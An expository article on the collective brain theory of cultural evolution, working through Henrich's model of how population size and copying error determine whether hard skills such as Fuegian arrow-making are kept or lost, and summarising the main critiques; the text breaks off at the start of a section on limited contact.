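# The collective brain theory: population size, connectedness and technological complexity

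## What the collective brain theory claims

The collective brain theory is about why some societies have more elaborate technology than others. It comes from the study of cultural evolution, which examines how skills, beliefs and customs change as people pass them on. According to the theory, the complexity of a society's technology depends more on how many people share knowledge, and how well connected they are, than on how clever each of them is. A collective brain is a population whose members learn from one another and so hold and improve knowledge that no single member could invent.

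One example is the bone-tipped arrow that foragers hunted with in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, cites a 1928 description of how they made it. The process took 14 steps and seven tools, four of which were used only for making arrows. It also took four kinds of wood and six other materials. The maker had to know how to straighten each kind of wood, carve a barbed head out of bone and fix the feathers to the shaft, and small errors had large effects on how the arrow performed. An intelligent castaway with a branch and a bone would be unlikely to work out how to make one. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, point out that many explorers, though their brains were as large as anyone's, failed to survive in unfamiliar country because they lacked the know-how that local people had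 inherited.

Difficulty here means how hard a skill is to learn, not how hard it is to do. Henrich contrasts making arrows with diving for shellfish in cold water, which Tasmanian women did. Diving takes strength and long practice, but he judged that a novice probably gains less from watching an expert diver than from watching an expert arrow-maker. He hoped that experimental archaeologists would test this.

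### Learning from others

Social learning means acquiring a skill or belief from someone else, called the demonstrator. Many animals learn socially, but human culture is also cumulative. Knowledge and technology grow over generations because learners keep and improve what they inherit. *Eureka!*, a paper on how innovation develops, identifies repeated modification towards greater complexity or efficiency as the hallmark of cumulative culture. Some researchers call this process "ratcheting". Learners don't need to understand what they keep. For example, people benefit from washing their hands after using a toilet even if they don't know about germs.

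The theory depends heavily on whom people copy. In vertical transmission, children copy their parents. In conformist transmission, learners adopt the most common behaviour, and in payoff-biased transmission, they copy people they consider more skilled or successful. The theory relies mainly on payoff bias, because a larger population helps learners who can observe many people and copy the best. A boy who only ever watches his father make arrows gains nothing from a thousand other arrow-makers in the district.

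Real learners mix these habits. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) describes a young hunter who picks out the three best hunters in the community and then does what most of them do. It also cites evidence that foragers learn first from their parents and later from others who do better. Researchers disagree about how much people learn from outside the family. Henrich's 2004 paper cites studies of small-scale societies in which parents account for 70 to 80 percent of the transmission of craft skills. It also cites work in both small-scale and industrial societies that puts the importance of parents nearer 5 percent. Henrich favored the low estimates because he thought the methods behind the high ones were faulty, but he called the issue far from settled.

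The theory is concerned with effective cultural population size, the number of learners who actually share information about a skill, which rarely matches a census count. In a rough calculation for Tasmania, Henrich started with an estimated 4,000 inhabitants at the time of European contact. Men and women did different work, so he counted only the sex that would learn a given skill and excluded children, which left about 1,000 people. Excluding older people, who seldom take up new practices, reduced the number to 800. The effective number can also exceed the headcount if members of a group often meet people from other groups. The Fuegians lived in semi-isolated bands, yet their basketry, cradles and clothing resembled those found all along the Chilean coast, which suggests that they were learning from a much larger pool of people. Connectedness refers to how often, and along which links,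 people or whole groups can learn from one another.

### Three claims under one name

Writers on the subject often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that larger populations are better at keeping difficult skills. The textbook chapter *Demography* illustrates this with a group of students who all try to copy the best arrowhead-maker they know. Most end up worse than their teacher, a few match him, and fewer still surpass him. In a large class somebody will probably reach the old standard, and the next class can learn from that person. If the class is small, there may be nobody that good, so the next class starts from a lower standard and the skill decays. Small populations can also lose skills by chance. Henrich and his co-authors cite a model by Lehmann, Aoki and Feldman in which small populations lose traits at random, much as they lose genetic variants,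 even when everybody copies only their parents.

It would count against this claim if a population shrank, or lost touch with its neighbours, and still kept its hardest skills for many generations. It would also count against it if easy skills vanished as often as hard ones, since Henrich's version predicts that the hard ones are lost. Any such test has to allow for people dropping tools they no longer need, because that kind of loss isn't evidence about how well people copy skills.

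The claim that larger populations invent more is separate from the claim that they preserve more knowledge, because a society could preserve everything its ancestors knew and add nothing. *Not by transmission alone* criticizes research on cultural evolution for focusing on how ideas spread and paying too little attention to where they come from. The weak form of the claim about invention is close to a truism, since twice as many people will have more ideas between them. The strong form is that inventions rise faster than population because each idea has more others to combine with. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite research on cities in which patents and inventors do rise more than proportionally with population. If inventions per head stayed flat or fell as populations grew, only the strong form would fail. The weak form would fail too if large, well-connected populations produced no more inventions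 in total than small ones. In Henrich's model, the same copying errors produce both loss and improvement, which may be why the claims about preservation and invention are so often made together.

Finally, the theory claims that connections can make up for a small population, so a small group in regular contact with its neighbours should be able to maintain tools as complex as those of a large, isolated group. Contact also lets groups adopt inventions made elsewhere. The Khanty of Siberia borrowed features from Russian horse-drawn sledges after finding that their traditional sledges could not take the strain of being pulled by snowmobiles. Prehistoric Texans got the bow and arrow by diffusion from elsewhere in North America, while the peoples of Australia never invented it, however useful they might have found it. To refute the claim, one would look for small groups with many outside ties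 whose toolkits were no richer than those of equally small, isolated groups in similar environments.

This last claim is dangerous because it can be used to rescue the other two from any bad result. When a study finds no relation between population and technology, a defender can always answer that the headcounts missed the contact between groups. Henrich and colleagues gave this answer to several studies by Mark Collard and his co-workers, and it does follow from the definition of effective population. But Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, then found that raw headcounts did predict the number of tools and tool parts in 40 farming and herding societies. Those headcounts also ignored contact, so Collard and colleagues doubted that contact could explain why headcounts had failed to predict technology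 among hunter-gatherers. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because headcounts could be a fair guide to effective population among farmers but a poor one among hunter-gatherers if hunter-gatherers mix more across group boundaries. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring contact directly instead of inferring it from the tools.

### What counts as complex

Many of these tests use a counting method that the anthropologist Oswalt set out in *An Anthropological Analysis of Food-Getting Technology* (1976). He counted only what he called subsistants, the things that people use directly to get food. A fish trap is a subsistant, and so is a stone that somebody picks up and throws at a duck, but a bare hand is not. A society's toolkit richness is the number of different subsistants it uses.

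Oswalt then broke each tool down into technounits, or different kinds of parts. He defined a technounit as an "integrated, physically distinct, and unique structural configuration" that contributes to the finished object. A digging stick, a branch with one end sharpened, has one technounit. A typical spear has three: the point, the shaft and the binding that holds them together. A society with only these two tools would have a toolkit richness of two, four technounits in total and an average of two technounits per tool.

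Repeated parts count once within a tool, so the poles of a fish weir add one technounit whether there are nine or 986. A part shared by several tools counts once for each tool, so six kinds of arrow that share four kinds of part contribute 24 technounits from those parts alone. Oswalt considered the average number of technounits per tool the best index of complexity, whereas Collard and colleagues use the total. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the two-tool society adds a one-piece throwing club, its total rises from four to five while its average falls from 2 to about 1.7.

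Oswalt deliberately ignored an object's material, the labour and skill needed to make it, the tools used and how long it lasted, so that he could compare societies all over the world. An arrow with a head, a shaft, feather vanes and two sets of bindings scores five, however hard it is to make. The count does not include the 14 steps in making the Fuegian arrow. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on explanations of human evolution, therefore treats the number of manufacturing steps, or procedural units, as a separate measure from the number of parts.

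Two other definitions depart further from Oswalt's. The economist Herbert Simon defined complexity by how much parts depend on one another, so a device with a few parts that constantly affect one another could rank above one with many parts that do not. Henrich's model is about how hard something is to learn, and he and his co-authors later pointed out that he used the word "complexity" in his paper only when he turned from the mathematics to the data. They defend Oswalt's counts as a reasonable stand-in for difficulty, provided that more parts make a thing harder to learn or remember. That is surely often true, but a study of whether population is linked to technounits is evidence for or against the theory only to the extent that technounits track difficulty.

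### From lost skills to innovation

The archaeologist Stephen Shennan proposed an early model in 2001. As Collard and colleagues summarise it, he adapted a model from population genetics to show that chance has more influence in small populations, where useful innovations may easily disappear and harmful ones persist. As the population grows, useful innovations are more likely to survive. In 2004, Henrich added the assumption that learners copy the most skilled person imperfectly, and derived from it a minimum number of learners below which a skill deteriorates. That minimum rises steeply with the difficulty of the skill.

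Muthukrishna and Henrich widened this into a general theory of innovation. They argue that a society doesn't need a genius to innovate, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron. They trace inventions to luck, to the recombination of existing ideas and to small improvements. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber when some rubber accidentally touched a hot stove, but he already knew what problems the rubber industry had. Darwin and Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, had read the same two authors and travelled among islands. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they chose these cases because there was no systematic survey. The cases are good evidence that inventors draw on other people's work, but they don't show how much individual talent adds, because nobody has counted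 the people who had the same books and luck and invented nothing.

According to the collective brain theory, three factors govern the rate of innovation. Sociality is the size and interconnectedness of a population, and it determines how many demonstrators a learner can choose from. Transmission fidelity is how closely the learner's skill matches the demonstrator's. Teaching, writing, a longer childhood and simpler procedures all raise it. Transmission variance is how much the results differ from one learner to the next. Most departures from the demonstrator's method make the result worse, but where people copy those who succeed, a rare improvement can spread without the failures spreading too.

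The factors that drive innovation can affect one another. If a task is simple enough for anyone to copy or work out, having more people to learn from adds little. If everyone is in contact with everyone else, they may all copy the same few successes, leaving little variety for new combinations. Muthukrishna and Henrich conclude that there is an optimal amount of connection, but they think real societies are still well short of it.

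Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, go further and argue that each lever can harm innovation as well as help it. They recast variance as cultural trait diversity, meaning differences in people's beliefs, skills and technologies, and model its downside. Suppose a group has to master M fields of knowledge and each member has a limited capacity b. A member who studies one field reaches skill b in it but has nothing in common with specialists in other fields. A member who studies all of them reaches only b/M in each but can talk to everybody. A small town therefore relies on a general physician, while New York can support doctors who treat one part of the kidney, as long as other specialists cover the rest of the body.

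The later form of the theory no longer implies that more people and more contact always bring better technology. This makes it more believable but harder to test, because a curve with a peak can fit both a rise and a fall in innovation unless researchers predict beforehand where the peak will be. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues published their paper in a journal issue on collective knowledge in "animals, humans and machines", and the theory is now applied to AI because a developer can run many AI instances (running copies of one model, each with its own working context) and let them share what they find.

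## Henrich's model of skill, copying error and population size

The claim that a small population loses its hardest skills rests on a short algebraic equation. Henrich and Boyd (2002) published it while arguing that ideas can evolve even if nobody copies them exactly. In 2004, Henrich used it to explain how a society could lose useful tools.

The model describes a population of N learners. Each has a level of skill, z, which could stand for how straight a person's arrow shafts are or how many separate techniques she knows. In every round, all the learners try to copy the most skilled person in the population. A round can be a season, with the same people trying again, or a generation, which is how Henrich interprets it for changes that take thousands of years. He uses the model to work out whether the population's average skill, z̄, rises or falls from one round to the next.

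### How copies differ from the original

Learners in the model usually fall short of the demonstrator by varying amounts, and none copies the demonstrator's skill exactly. Henrich represents their results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The curve peaks at the most common result, which is a distance α (alpha) below the demonstrator's skill, and β (beta) measures how widely the results spread. The end of the tail lies above the demonstrator's skill because a few learners do better through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

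The sizes of α and β depend on the skill as well as on the people learning it. If a technique is hard to learn and everybody misunderstands it in the same way, α is large and β is small. Henrich and Boyd think some religious beliefs are like this and would not expect them to improve cumulatively. If a technique is hard to learn and everybody misunderstands it differently, α and β are both large. If most people learn it fairly accurately but a few make very large errors, α is small and β is large.

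Henrich chose the Gumbel distribution because it tends to appear when people repeatedly take the highest value from large samples, as his learners do. It is also convenient because the highest of N Gumbel values itself follows a Gumbel distribution with the same spread, so the same algebra works in every generation. He repeated the calculation with the logistic distribution, another bell-shaped curve, and found much the same relation between difficulty and population size.

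### From the Price equation to the change in skill

Henrich starts from the Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary biology that holds for anything that varies and changes over time:

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) + E(f Δz)

Here Δz̄ is the change in average skill, and f is how often learners copy a particular person compared with the average person. The covariance, Cov(f, z), measures selection and is positive when skilled people attract more than their share of learners. The expectation, E(f Δz), is the average difference in skill between a learner and the person they copy, counting each person as often as others copy them.

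If every learner copies the most skilled person, selection contributes the gap between that person's skill and the average. In a population of N people whose skills follow a Gumbel distribution with spread β, that gap is β ln N on average. Skills follow this distribution because each generation's demonstrators acquired their own skills by the same kind of copying.

Copying errors then take away some of this gain. The average loss is a little smaller than α, because the long upper tail pulls the average of a Gumbel distribution above its peak by 0.577β (the number is Euler's constant). The average learner therefore falls short of the demonstrator by α − 0.577β, and the change in average skill is

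Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − 0.577β)

or, as Henrich writes it,

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012) makes the equation easier to read by separating what learners gain by choosing the best demonstrator from what they lose in copying. Average skill rises if the gain is larger than the loss.

Mesoudi's online tutorial *Model 9* uses a skill with α = 30 and β = 15, so the average copy loses about 21.3 points. In a population of one, there is nobody better to choose, so average skill falls by the full 21.3 points. With two people to choose from, the better one is on average 10.4 points above the mean. This advantage grows to 16.5 points with three people and 20.8 with four, which is still slightly too small to offset the loss. With five people it reaches 24.1 points, and average skill begins to rise.

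### The critical population size

Average skill holds steady when Δz̄ is zero. Solving the equation for N gives the critical population size:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

where exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. A population larger than N* improves the skill and a smaller one loses it. In Mesoudi's case N* is 4.15.

Only the ratio α/β affects this threshold, and Henrich treats the ratio as the measure of how hard a skill is to learn. Vaesen prefers the average loss, α − 0.577β. He compares a skill for which α and β are both 9 with one for which both are 0.1. The two skills have the same ratio and therefore the same critical size, but the average loss is 3.8 for the first and 0.042 for the second. Nearly everyone who learns the second skill comes very close to the demonstrator. The ratio determines whether a skill improves or declines in a given population, but not how fast.

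Suppose a pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000, as in Henrich's illustration. For a hard skill, with a ratio of 8.5, the critical size is about 2,760. The skill improves by 0.37β per generation before the drop and deteriorates by 1.02β per generation after it. An easy skill, with a ratio of 6, has a critical size of only about 227, so it keeps improving after the drop, but at about half the speed.

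| Difficulty (α/β) | Critical size (N*) | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87β | +1.48β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.48β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| 8.5 | 2,760 | +0.37β | −1.02β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.52β |

This is why a shrinking population loses hard skills first. A population of N learners can sustain skills up to a ratio of 0.577 + ln N, which is about 8.87 for 4,000 learners and 7.48 for 1,000. If the population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, skills between those limits start to decline, while easier skills can keep improving. The same society can therefore improve its stone tools while its bone tools deteriorate, as Henrich believes happened in Tasmania. His graph uses a ratio of 9 for the hard skill, which he describes as improving slowly at 4,000 learners. By his equation it would already be declining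 slightly, but this error doesn't affect the argument.

A larger population is more likely to include a learner who outdoes the demonstrator. With a ratio of 8.5, each learner has about a 1 in 4,900 chance of doing so. The chance that at least one learner succeeds in a given generation is 56 percent among 4,000 learners and 18 percent among 1,000.

Simulations in the textbook chapter *Demography* roughly agree with the formula. They give critical population sizes of 639 for a ratio of 7 and 4,806 for a ratio of 9, compared with 616 and 4,550 from the formula. Most of the difference probably arises because all the simulated learners started with identical skill, so in the first of the 200 generations there was nobody better to copy.

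Dwight Read, a critic of the model, thought ratios this high were unrealistic. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, replied with the example of an archery school. A grandmaster who scores 150 on a test trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. Henrich sets α at 120 and β at 20, a ratio of 6, and asks whether this seems implausible. With those values, however, only about a third of the pupils would score between 20 and 40. For most of them to score in that range, the spread, β, would have to be smaller, which would make the ratio even higher.

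Henrich then asks what would happen if the best pupil in each class became the next grandmaster, and how this would change if each class had only ten pupils. With his values of α and β, the best of 1,000 pupils would score about 180 on average, so the school would improve. The best of ten would score about 88, and the best of that pupil's own ten pupils would score about 25.

### Why variation helps and why extra people add less and less

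A wider spread of errors helps because the next generation copies only the best result, and a larger β puts the best person further above the average. Henrich and Boyd used this point against the anthropologists Dan Sperber and Scott Atran, who had argued that people copy too inaccurately for selection among ideas to produce cumulative improvement. If α doubles but β triples, a population that was improving will still improve, and the critical size falls. For example, if α/β starts at 6, it drops to 4, and the critical size drops from 227 to about 31.

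The change per generation depends on the logarithm of population size, so each doubling of the population adds the same amount, 0.69β. Going from 50 learners to 100 adds as much as going from 5 million to 10 million. The best of a million learners is only twice as far above the average as the best of a thousand, because ln 1,000,000 is twice ln 1,000.

The critical size rises steeply with difficulty. Every increase of 1 in the ratio α/β multiplies the critical size by about 2.7. If the ratio doubles from 6 to 12, the critical size goes from 227 to about 91,000, a 400-fold increase. Better teaching may therefore achieve more than a larger population. Teaching that reduces α by an amount equal to β, without changing β, does as much good as multiplying the number of learners by about 2.7.

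### Why skills decline slowly

A population that falls below the critical size loses the skill gradually. The first generation after the drop still copies the best person from the larger population, but imperfectly, so the next generation starts from a slightly lower standard, and the loss repeats. In the worked example, the average falls by about one β per generation.

A gifted inventor only delays the decline. If someone improves on the best existing technique by 5β, everyone copies her, and the next generation's average is 5β higher than it would have been. But the population is no larger, so the decline continues at the same rate and uses up the gain in about five generations. Henrich uses this result to distinguish his explanation from random drift, in which small populations lose skills by chance. If chance were the only cause, people could reinvent a useful tool and it would spread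 again, whereas in his model people can reinvent a hard skill many times without keeping it long enough for archaeologists to find any trace.

Henrich expects the decline to stop when the population settles on simpler techniques that it can sustain, with a smaller α or a larger β. People might use throwing clubs and one-piece spears, for example, instead of boomerangs and barbed spears. The equation alone doesn't produce this stopping point, because with α and β fixed, average skill falls by the same amount each generation forever, as Mesoudi notes, and in a large population it rises forever.

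Mesoudi's remedy is to let α grow with average skill, on the grounds that more advanced techniques are harder to learn. In the simplest version, α equals average skill multiplied by a constant, c. The change is then zero when

z̄ = β(0.577 + ln N)/c

so every population size has its own resting level. A drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000 lowers that level by about 16 percent. If c is small, the population approaches the new level gradually, losing less in each generation as the skill becomes easier to copy. This comes closer to what Henrich describes than his own equation does.

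### Learning from parents

Not everyone learns from the best. To allow for this, Henrich introduces p, the share of learning that comes from the most skilled person, and assigns the remaining share, 1 − p, to parents. The equation becomes

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Learners who copy their parents match, on average, the previous generation's mean skill, so they contribute no change. Those who copy the best person contribute the same change as before. Since p multiplies the whole expression, it affects the speed of change but not its direction, and the critical population size is the same for any p above 0. If parents account for 75 percent of learning, the hard skill in the worked example declines by about 0.25β per generation instead of 1.02β.

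If p is 0, average skill doesn't change at any population size, because nobody prefers a good demonstrator to a bad one. Vaesen points out that the equation gives the same result when learners choose their demonstrators at random. In his reply to Read, Henrich offers two ways to interpret a value of p between 0 and 1. Either some people learn only from a parent and others only from the best person, or everybody learns from a parent first and a proportion p later learn from the best person.

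This result holds only if children match their parents' skill on average. If they lost as much skill copying a parent as copying the best person, p would multiply only the gain from selection, β ln N, and the full copying loss would apply whatever p was. The critical size would then rise as p fell. With p at 0.5, the hard skill would need about 7.6 million learners instead of 2,760. Whether parental copying affects the critical size therefore depends on how accurately children learn from their parents, which p doesn't measure.

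### Copying success instead of skill

Learners often can't see skill directly. They may know how much meat a hunter brings home without knowing which of his habits explain it. Henrich allows for this by treating z as hunting success and adding a variable y for something that contributes to success, such as the length of a hunter's arrows. The selection term for y is then

λ ρ Var(y)

where Var(y) measures how much hunters differ in y, λ measures how much y affects success, and ρ measures how much success affects whom people copy. If any of the three is zero, selection on y stops. Copying errors continue as before, so they can wear away a useful technique if it makes little visible difference to a hunter's success.

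Henrich uses the same algebra to answer Read's objection that the model ignores the difference between knowledge and physical technique. Both contribute to success, and learners can lose part of either in copying. Whichever is more weakly selected relative to its copying loss will limit the skill as a whole.

### What the model assumes

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Every learner can identify and copy the most skilled person in the whole population. N is therefore both the size of the population and the number of people each learner can choose from, two things that Baldini, in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, separates. Henrich considers the assumption cautious, because learners with less choice would lose skills more easily. Vaesen adds that it is cautious only for explaining losses, not gains.
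- The average learner falls short of the demonstrator, even after practice and experiment. Henrich's reason is that people will already have made the improvements that ordinary experience suggests, leaving only those that are hard to work out.
- Skills and copying errors follow a Gumbel distribution or something close to it, and learners make their mistakes independently of one another.
- For any given skill, α and β are the same in large and small populations, and they don't change as people become more skilled. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities.
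- Where children learn from their parents, they lose nothing on average, and the spread of skill in the population stays the same.
- Technology does not affect the number of learners. Henrich acknowledges that in reality better tools can alter the size and density of a population.
- Everyone goes on trying to learn the skill. Nobody gives it up because it takes too long to master or no longer brings in enough food.

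## Theoretical criticisms and alternative models

Henrich's critics question his assumptions about whom people copy, what makes a skill complex and what people do when a skill starts to decline, but few dispute his algebra. Other modellers have changed these assumptions, which helps to show how much his results depend on each one.

### Whom people copy

Henrich considered it cautious to assume that every learner copies the most skilled person. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object that population size stops mattering under other copying rules. If learners pick demonstrators at random, and lose as much in copying them as they would in copying the best, the gain from selecting a skilled demonstrator disappears. Average skill then falls by α − 0.577β per generation, regardless of population size. Henrich's assumption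 is therefore cautious for predicting that a skill will decline, but not for attributing the decline to a shrinking population.

The evidence for this objection comes mostly from simulations that Vaesen ran in 2012, using a version of Henrich's model that Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas had adapted in 2009 to explain why elaborate tools and art appeared in the late Ice Age. In their version, a child first copies a parent, with the usual errors. The child may then learn from a more skilled adult, and is more likely to choose one with a bigger advantage, but keeps the result only if it is an improvement. Vaesen changed how children choose the adult. When they chose at random, population size mattered only below about 50 people. When they preferred adults close to the most common level of skill, it didn't matter at all. Even under the original rule, 1,000 people could sustain skills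 hardly more difficult than 250 people could.

At the time, Vaesen judged that Henrich's model "largely withstands" such tests because it was meant to explain a loss. He was more critical of Powell's model, which was meant to explain a gain. In 2016, he and his co-authors used the same simulations to criticize Henrich's model too, and added new ones in which children learn only from a parent of the same sex. Population size had no effect in these either.

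Henrich and colleagues reply that Henrich's equation already includes this result as the case where p is zero, and that any higher value restores the link between population size and technological complexity. They are right about the algebra, but the critical population size stays the same only if children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. So it matters how much people learn from outside the family and how they choose whom to copy.

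Both sides cite fieldwork, some of it the same. Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies of small-scale societies in which parents do most of the teaching. They also cite MacDonald's review of how people learn to hunt, in which the main demonstrator may be a father, both parents, an uncle, a sibling, a distant relative or somebody unrelated. Henrich and colleagues focus on the sequence described in the same review, in which children start by learning from their fathers or both parents, then begin to hunt with older peers and other men in adolescence.

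The two sides also disagree about Jordan's research among the Khanty of Siberia. The critics stress that after learning from their parents, people copy peers, follow the majority, copy what works or experiment for themselves, depending on the trait. The defenders point to skis, where sons learn the basic design from their parents and then adjust it based on how well it performs.

Henrich and colleagues think that interviews exaggerate the role of parents, because people tend to name whoever taught them first. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, yet the same study describes boys and young men learning from great elephant hunters and prestigious shamans. Aunger checked the role of parents more directly in the Congo Basin. People there also tended to name their parents as their teachers, but when Aunger compared adults' food taboos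 with those of their parents, they didn't match. This is good evidence that people go on learning outside the family. It isn't evidence that they seek out successful people to learn from, because food taboos have no obvious payoff that a learner could see.

Some cases suggest that learners look beyond their parents for skilled teachers. In Fiji, villagers turn to non-parents more often for difficult skills and for skills in which people differ widely. The Penan of Borneo learned from other groups to lure pigs and deer by imitating macaque calls, and a renowned expert then taught the technique to his son, his nephews and several men from a neighbouring people. The evidence from honey gatherers in southern India is weaker, because they turn from their fathers to brothers and older relatives, who may simply be the people nearby. Henrich and colleagues concede that some field studies can't show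 whether learners were responding to success, prestige or age.

On balance, the fieldwork makes it implausible that people learn only from their parents. It also counts against the critics' alternative, in which people learn from a parent and then from someone at random, at least for skills in which experts stand out. But none of these studies shows learners finding the best person among thousands. Henrich and colleagues suggest a less demanding rule, such as copying anyone who is 20 percent better than one's mother. Under that rule, a learner with more contacts is more likely to meet someone worth copying, but people she never meets don't help her.

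Laboratory experiments also give the defenders some support. Three experiments let people choose between copying the successful and copying the majority. In two of them, people preferred to copy the successful. In the third, individuals differed, but copying the successful was more common when one option clearly paid better, and copying the majority was more common when people only had to coordinate. The participants were mostly Western students. In a computer simulation by Muthukrishna and others, a small population starts with little social learning, and everybody gets a second chance to improve by their own efforts. Natural selection still favours people who learn first from their parents and later from more successful adults. This is a reason to expect such learners to evolve, but it doesn't show how people learned in any particular prehistoric society.

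### The spread of copying errors

Critics also doubted the Gumbel distribution, whose long upper tail gives large populations many exceptional learners. Vaesen replaced it with a normal distribution of the same variance and found that population size still mattered, but less. By his formula, a fall from 4,000 to 1,000 learners lowers the average copying loss that a population can withstand by about 0.5β, compared with 1.4β under the Gumbel distribution. Such a fall would therefore put a smaller range of skills at risk.

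Few field studies have measured the curve. Henrich and colleagues cite Bell's study of women in Tonga who were learning a weaving technique that Tongans lost after European contact and that weavers began to reconstruct from a tattered museum specimen. The women's skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β made loss plausible if the instructors were not skilled enough. The study shows that researchers can measure the model's two main quantities, though the curve may differ for other crafts, such as arrow-making or boatbuilding.

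### Skills whose parts depend on one another

Henrich treats a skill as complex if it is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) ask what happens if complexity instead means how strongly the parts of a skill affect one another, as Herbert Simon proposed. Striking a flake from a prepared stone core, for example, involves preparing the surface, positioning the core, gripping the hammerstone and delivering the blow. A small change in one of these can spoil the others.

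Their model represents a skill as a string of ones and zeros, in which each digit shows which of two ways one part of the skill is done. Each part contributes a value between 0 and 1, and the skill's score is the average of these values. Changing a part affects only its own value if the parts are independent, but also alters the values of others if they are connected. Suppose a skill has three parts and a copying error raises the value of the third from 0.3 to 0.6. If the parts are independent, the score rises by 0.1. If they are connected and the same error also lowers the value of the first part from 0.7 to 0.3, the score falls by about 0.03.

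Querbes and colleagues compared populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations, using 6,000 randomly generated sets of values. When everybody copied the person with the highest score, the larger population kept its advantage in most settings, though not when copying errors were very frequent. If the chance of copying somebody was instead proportional to that person's score, the larger population kept a consistent advantage only when the skill had few parts or few connections between them, or when the error rate was low. In some of the hardest settings, even populations of 10,000 did no better than populations of 10.

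They give two reasons. The first is that a good design is unstable, because one mistake can change the value of dozens of parts. With 50 parts and a 1 percent chance of error in each, about 40 percent of copies contain at least one mistake. The second is that good designs are hard to spot, because the score is an average over many parts and so most designs score close to 0.5. A 50-part design that scores 0.6 is better than about 99 percent of random designs, but a learner is only 1.2 times as likely to copy it as one that scores 0.5.

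Henrich and colleagues answer that the version in which everybody copies the best supports Henrich, and that the other version almost guarantees failure. In some of its settings, a learner makes an average of 25 mistakes in 50 parts, which is equivalent to picking a design at random. The objection is fair for those settings, but larger populations also lost their advantage in a few cases where learners averaged only half a mistake per copy. For those cases, Henrich and colleagues have a better argument, that the model does not explain how people could have developed such fragile technology in the first place. They also note that Simon was largely concerned with hierarchy, which the model leaves out. In a tool made of separate sub-assemblies, a mistake in the binding need not alter how every other part works.

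The simulations show that a large population needs learners who can discriminate fairly sharply between good and mediocre results. Querbes and colleagues tested perfect and very weak discrimination, and real learners probably fall between them.

The mathematician Kimmo Eriksson raised a more general difficulty in a comment on Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*. Henrich puts every version of a skill on a single scale from worse to better, and Eriksson thinks modellers should first work out what that scale would mean for actual tools. Stone beads from Khambhat in India, for example, are about as simple as an object can be if one counts parts, but the technique for making them is exceptionally demanding.

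### What people do when a skill declines

Henrich expects that people whose skill is falling will eventually settle on an easier technique. Andersson and Read point out that this step, which produces the theory's best-known prediction, is informal and not part of his equation.

Vaesen and colleagues think a group that loses skilled members has options besides adopting simpler technology. Because skill depends heavily on practice, a group that has lost its best teachers could spend more time practising. In another example, a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets loses members to disease, and its less skilled survivors catch only 90. Henrich would expect the survivors to switch to a simpler method, such as fishing with hand lines. But they might keep using nets because they have fewer people to feed, because a smaller catch needs a smaller crew, because switching would take time and effort,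 or because they feel bound by tradition. They might also store more food, trade more or rely on other resources.

The example shows that a single loss of skill need not end a technique. In Henrich's model, however, the loss repeats in every generation. If the catch fell by another ten fish each time, the nets would be useless after ten generations, and people could not ignore the losses for nearly that long. Practice is a better response because it can halt the decline. To offset a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it would have to reduce the typical copying loss, α, by about 1.4β. Whether people could spare the time depends on the skill and on their other work, and the model includes neither.

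Henrich and colleagues add that skills don't always decline gradually. A hunter who forgets how to make a bowstring has no working bow, and what he knows about shaping the wood and fletching the arrows becomes useless. A group can therefore lose a whole technology by forgetting how to make one part of it, if nobody else can supply the missing knowledge.

Similarly, the critics say that Powell's model needs people always to adopt more complex tools as their population grows, although added complexity can make a tool worse. Inuit hunters attached floats to their harpoons to make it harder for a seal to dive, but too many floats would have got in the way. Henrich and colleagues deny that the model assumes this, since it tracks useful skill and lets learners keep whatever works better. This answers the complaint about the simulation, but it remains unclear how reliably greater skill produces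 more complicated objects, which are what archaeologists find.

### Whether skills are near the limit

A fall in population can harm a skill only if most of that population was needed to sustain it. Andersson and Read imagine a population of 20,000 in which 20 people are enough to sustain any skill. Cutting the population to 5,000, or doubling it to 40,000, would not affect these skills. They contend that forager societies are like this. Foragers live in largely self-sufficient groups of a few dozen, each of which needs the full set of skills, so they can't depend on techniques that only a few people in a large region have mastered. Neighbouring groups meet, but Andersson and Read doubt that the groups spend enough time together to pass on skills that require long, close contact with an expert.

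Read's earlier objection to high values of α/β leads to much the same conclusion. In Henrich's equation, a skill with a ratio of 4 has a critical size of about 31 learners, roughly the size of a forager camp. If Read is right that ratios above 4 are unrealistic, a single large camp could sustain nearly all its members' skills.

There is some evidence against this. The Aka differ widely in their skill at hunting elephants, and the Penan technique for calling pigs did pass between peoples. The theory also gives a reason to expect skills to be close to the limit of what a population can sustain. If more advanced techniques are harder to learn, as Mesoudi assumes, a population that stays stable for long enough will improve its skills until maintaining them takes nearly all its learners. But this applies only where further improvement remains useful. In berry picking, an example from Andersson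 and Read, the number of berries soon matters more than the picker's skill. A society could therefore have some skills near the limit and others far below it, and a fall in population would threaten only those near it.

### Limited contact and the cost of learning

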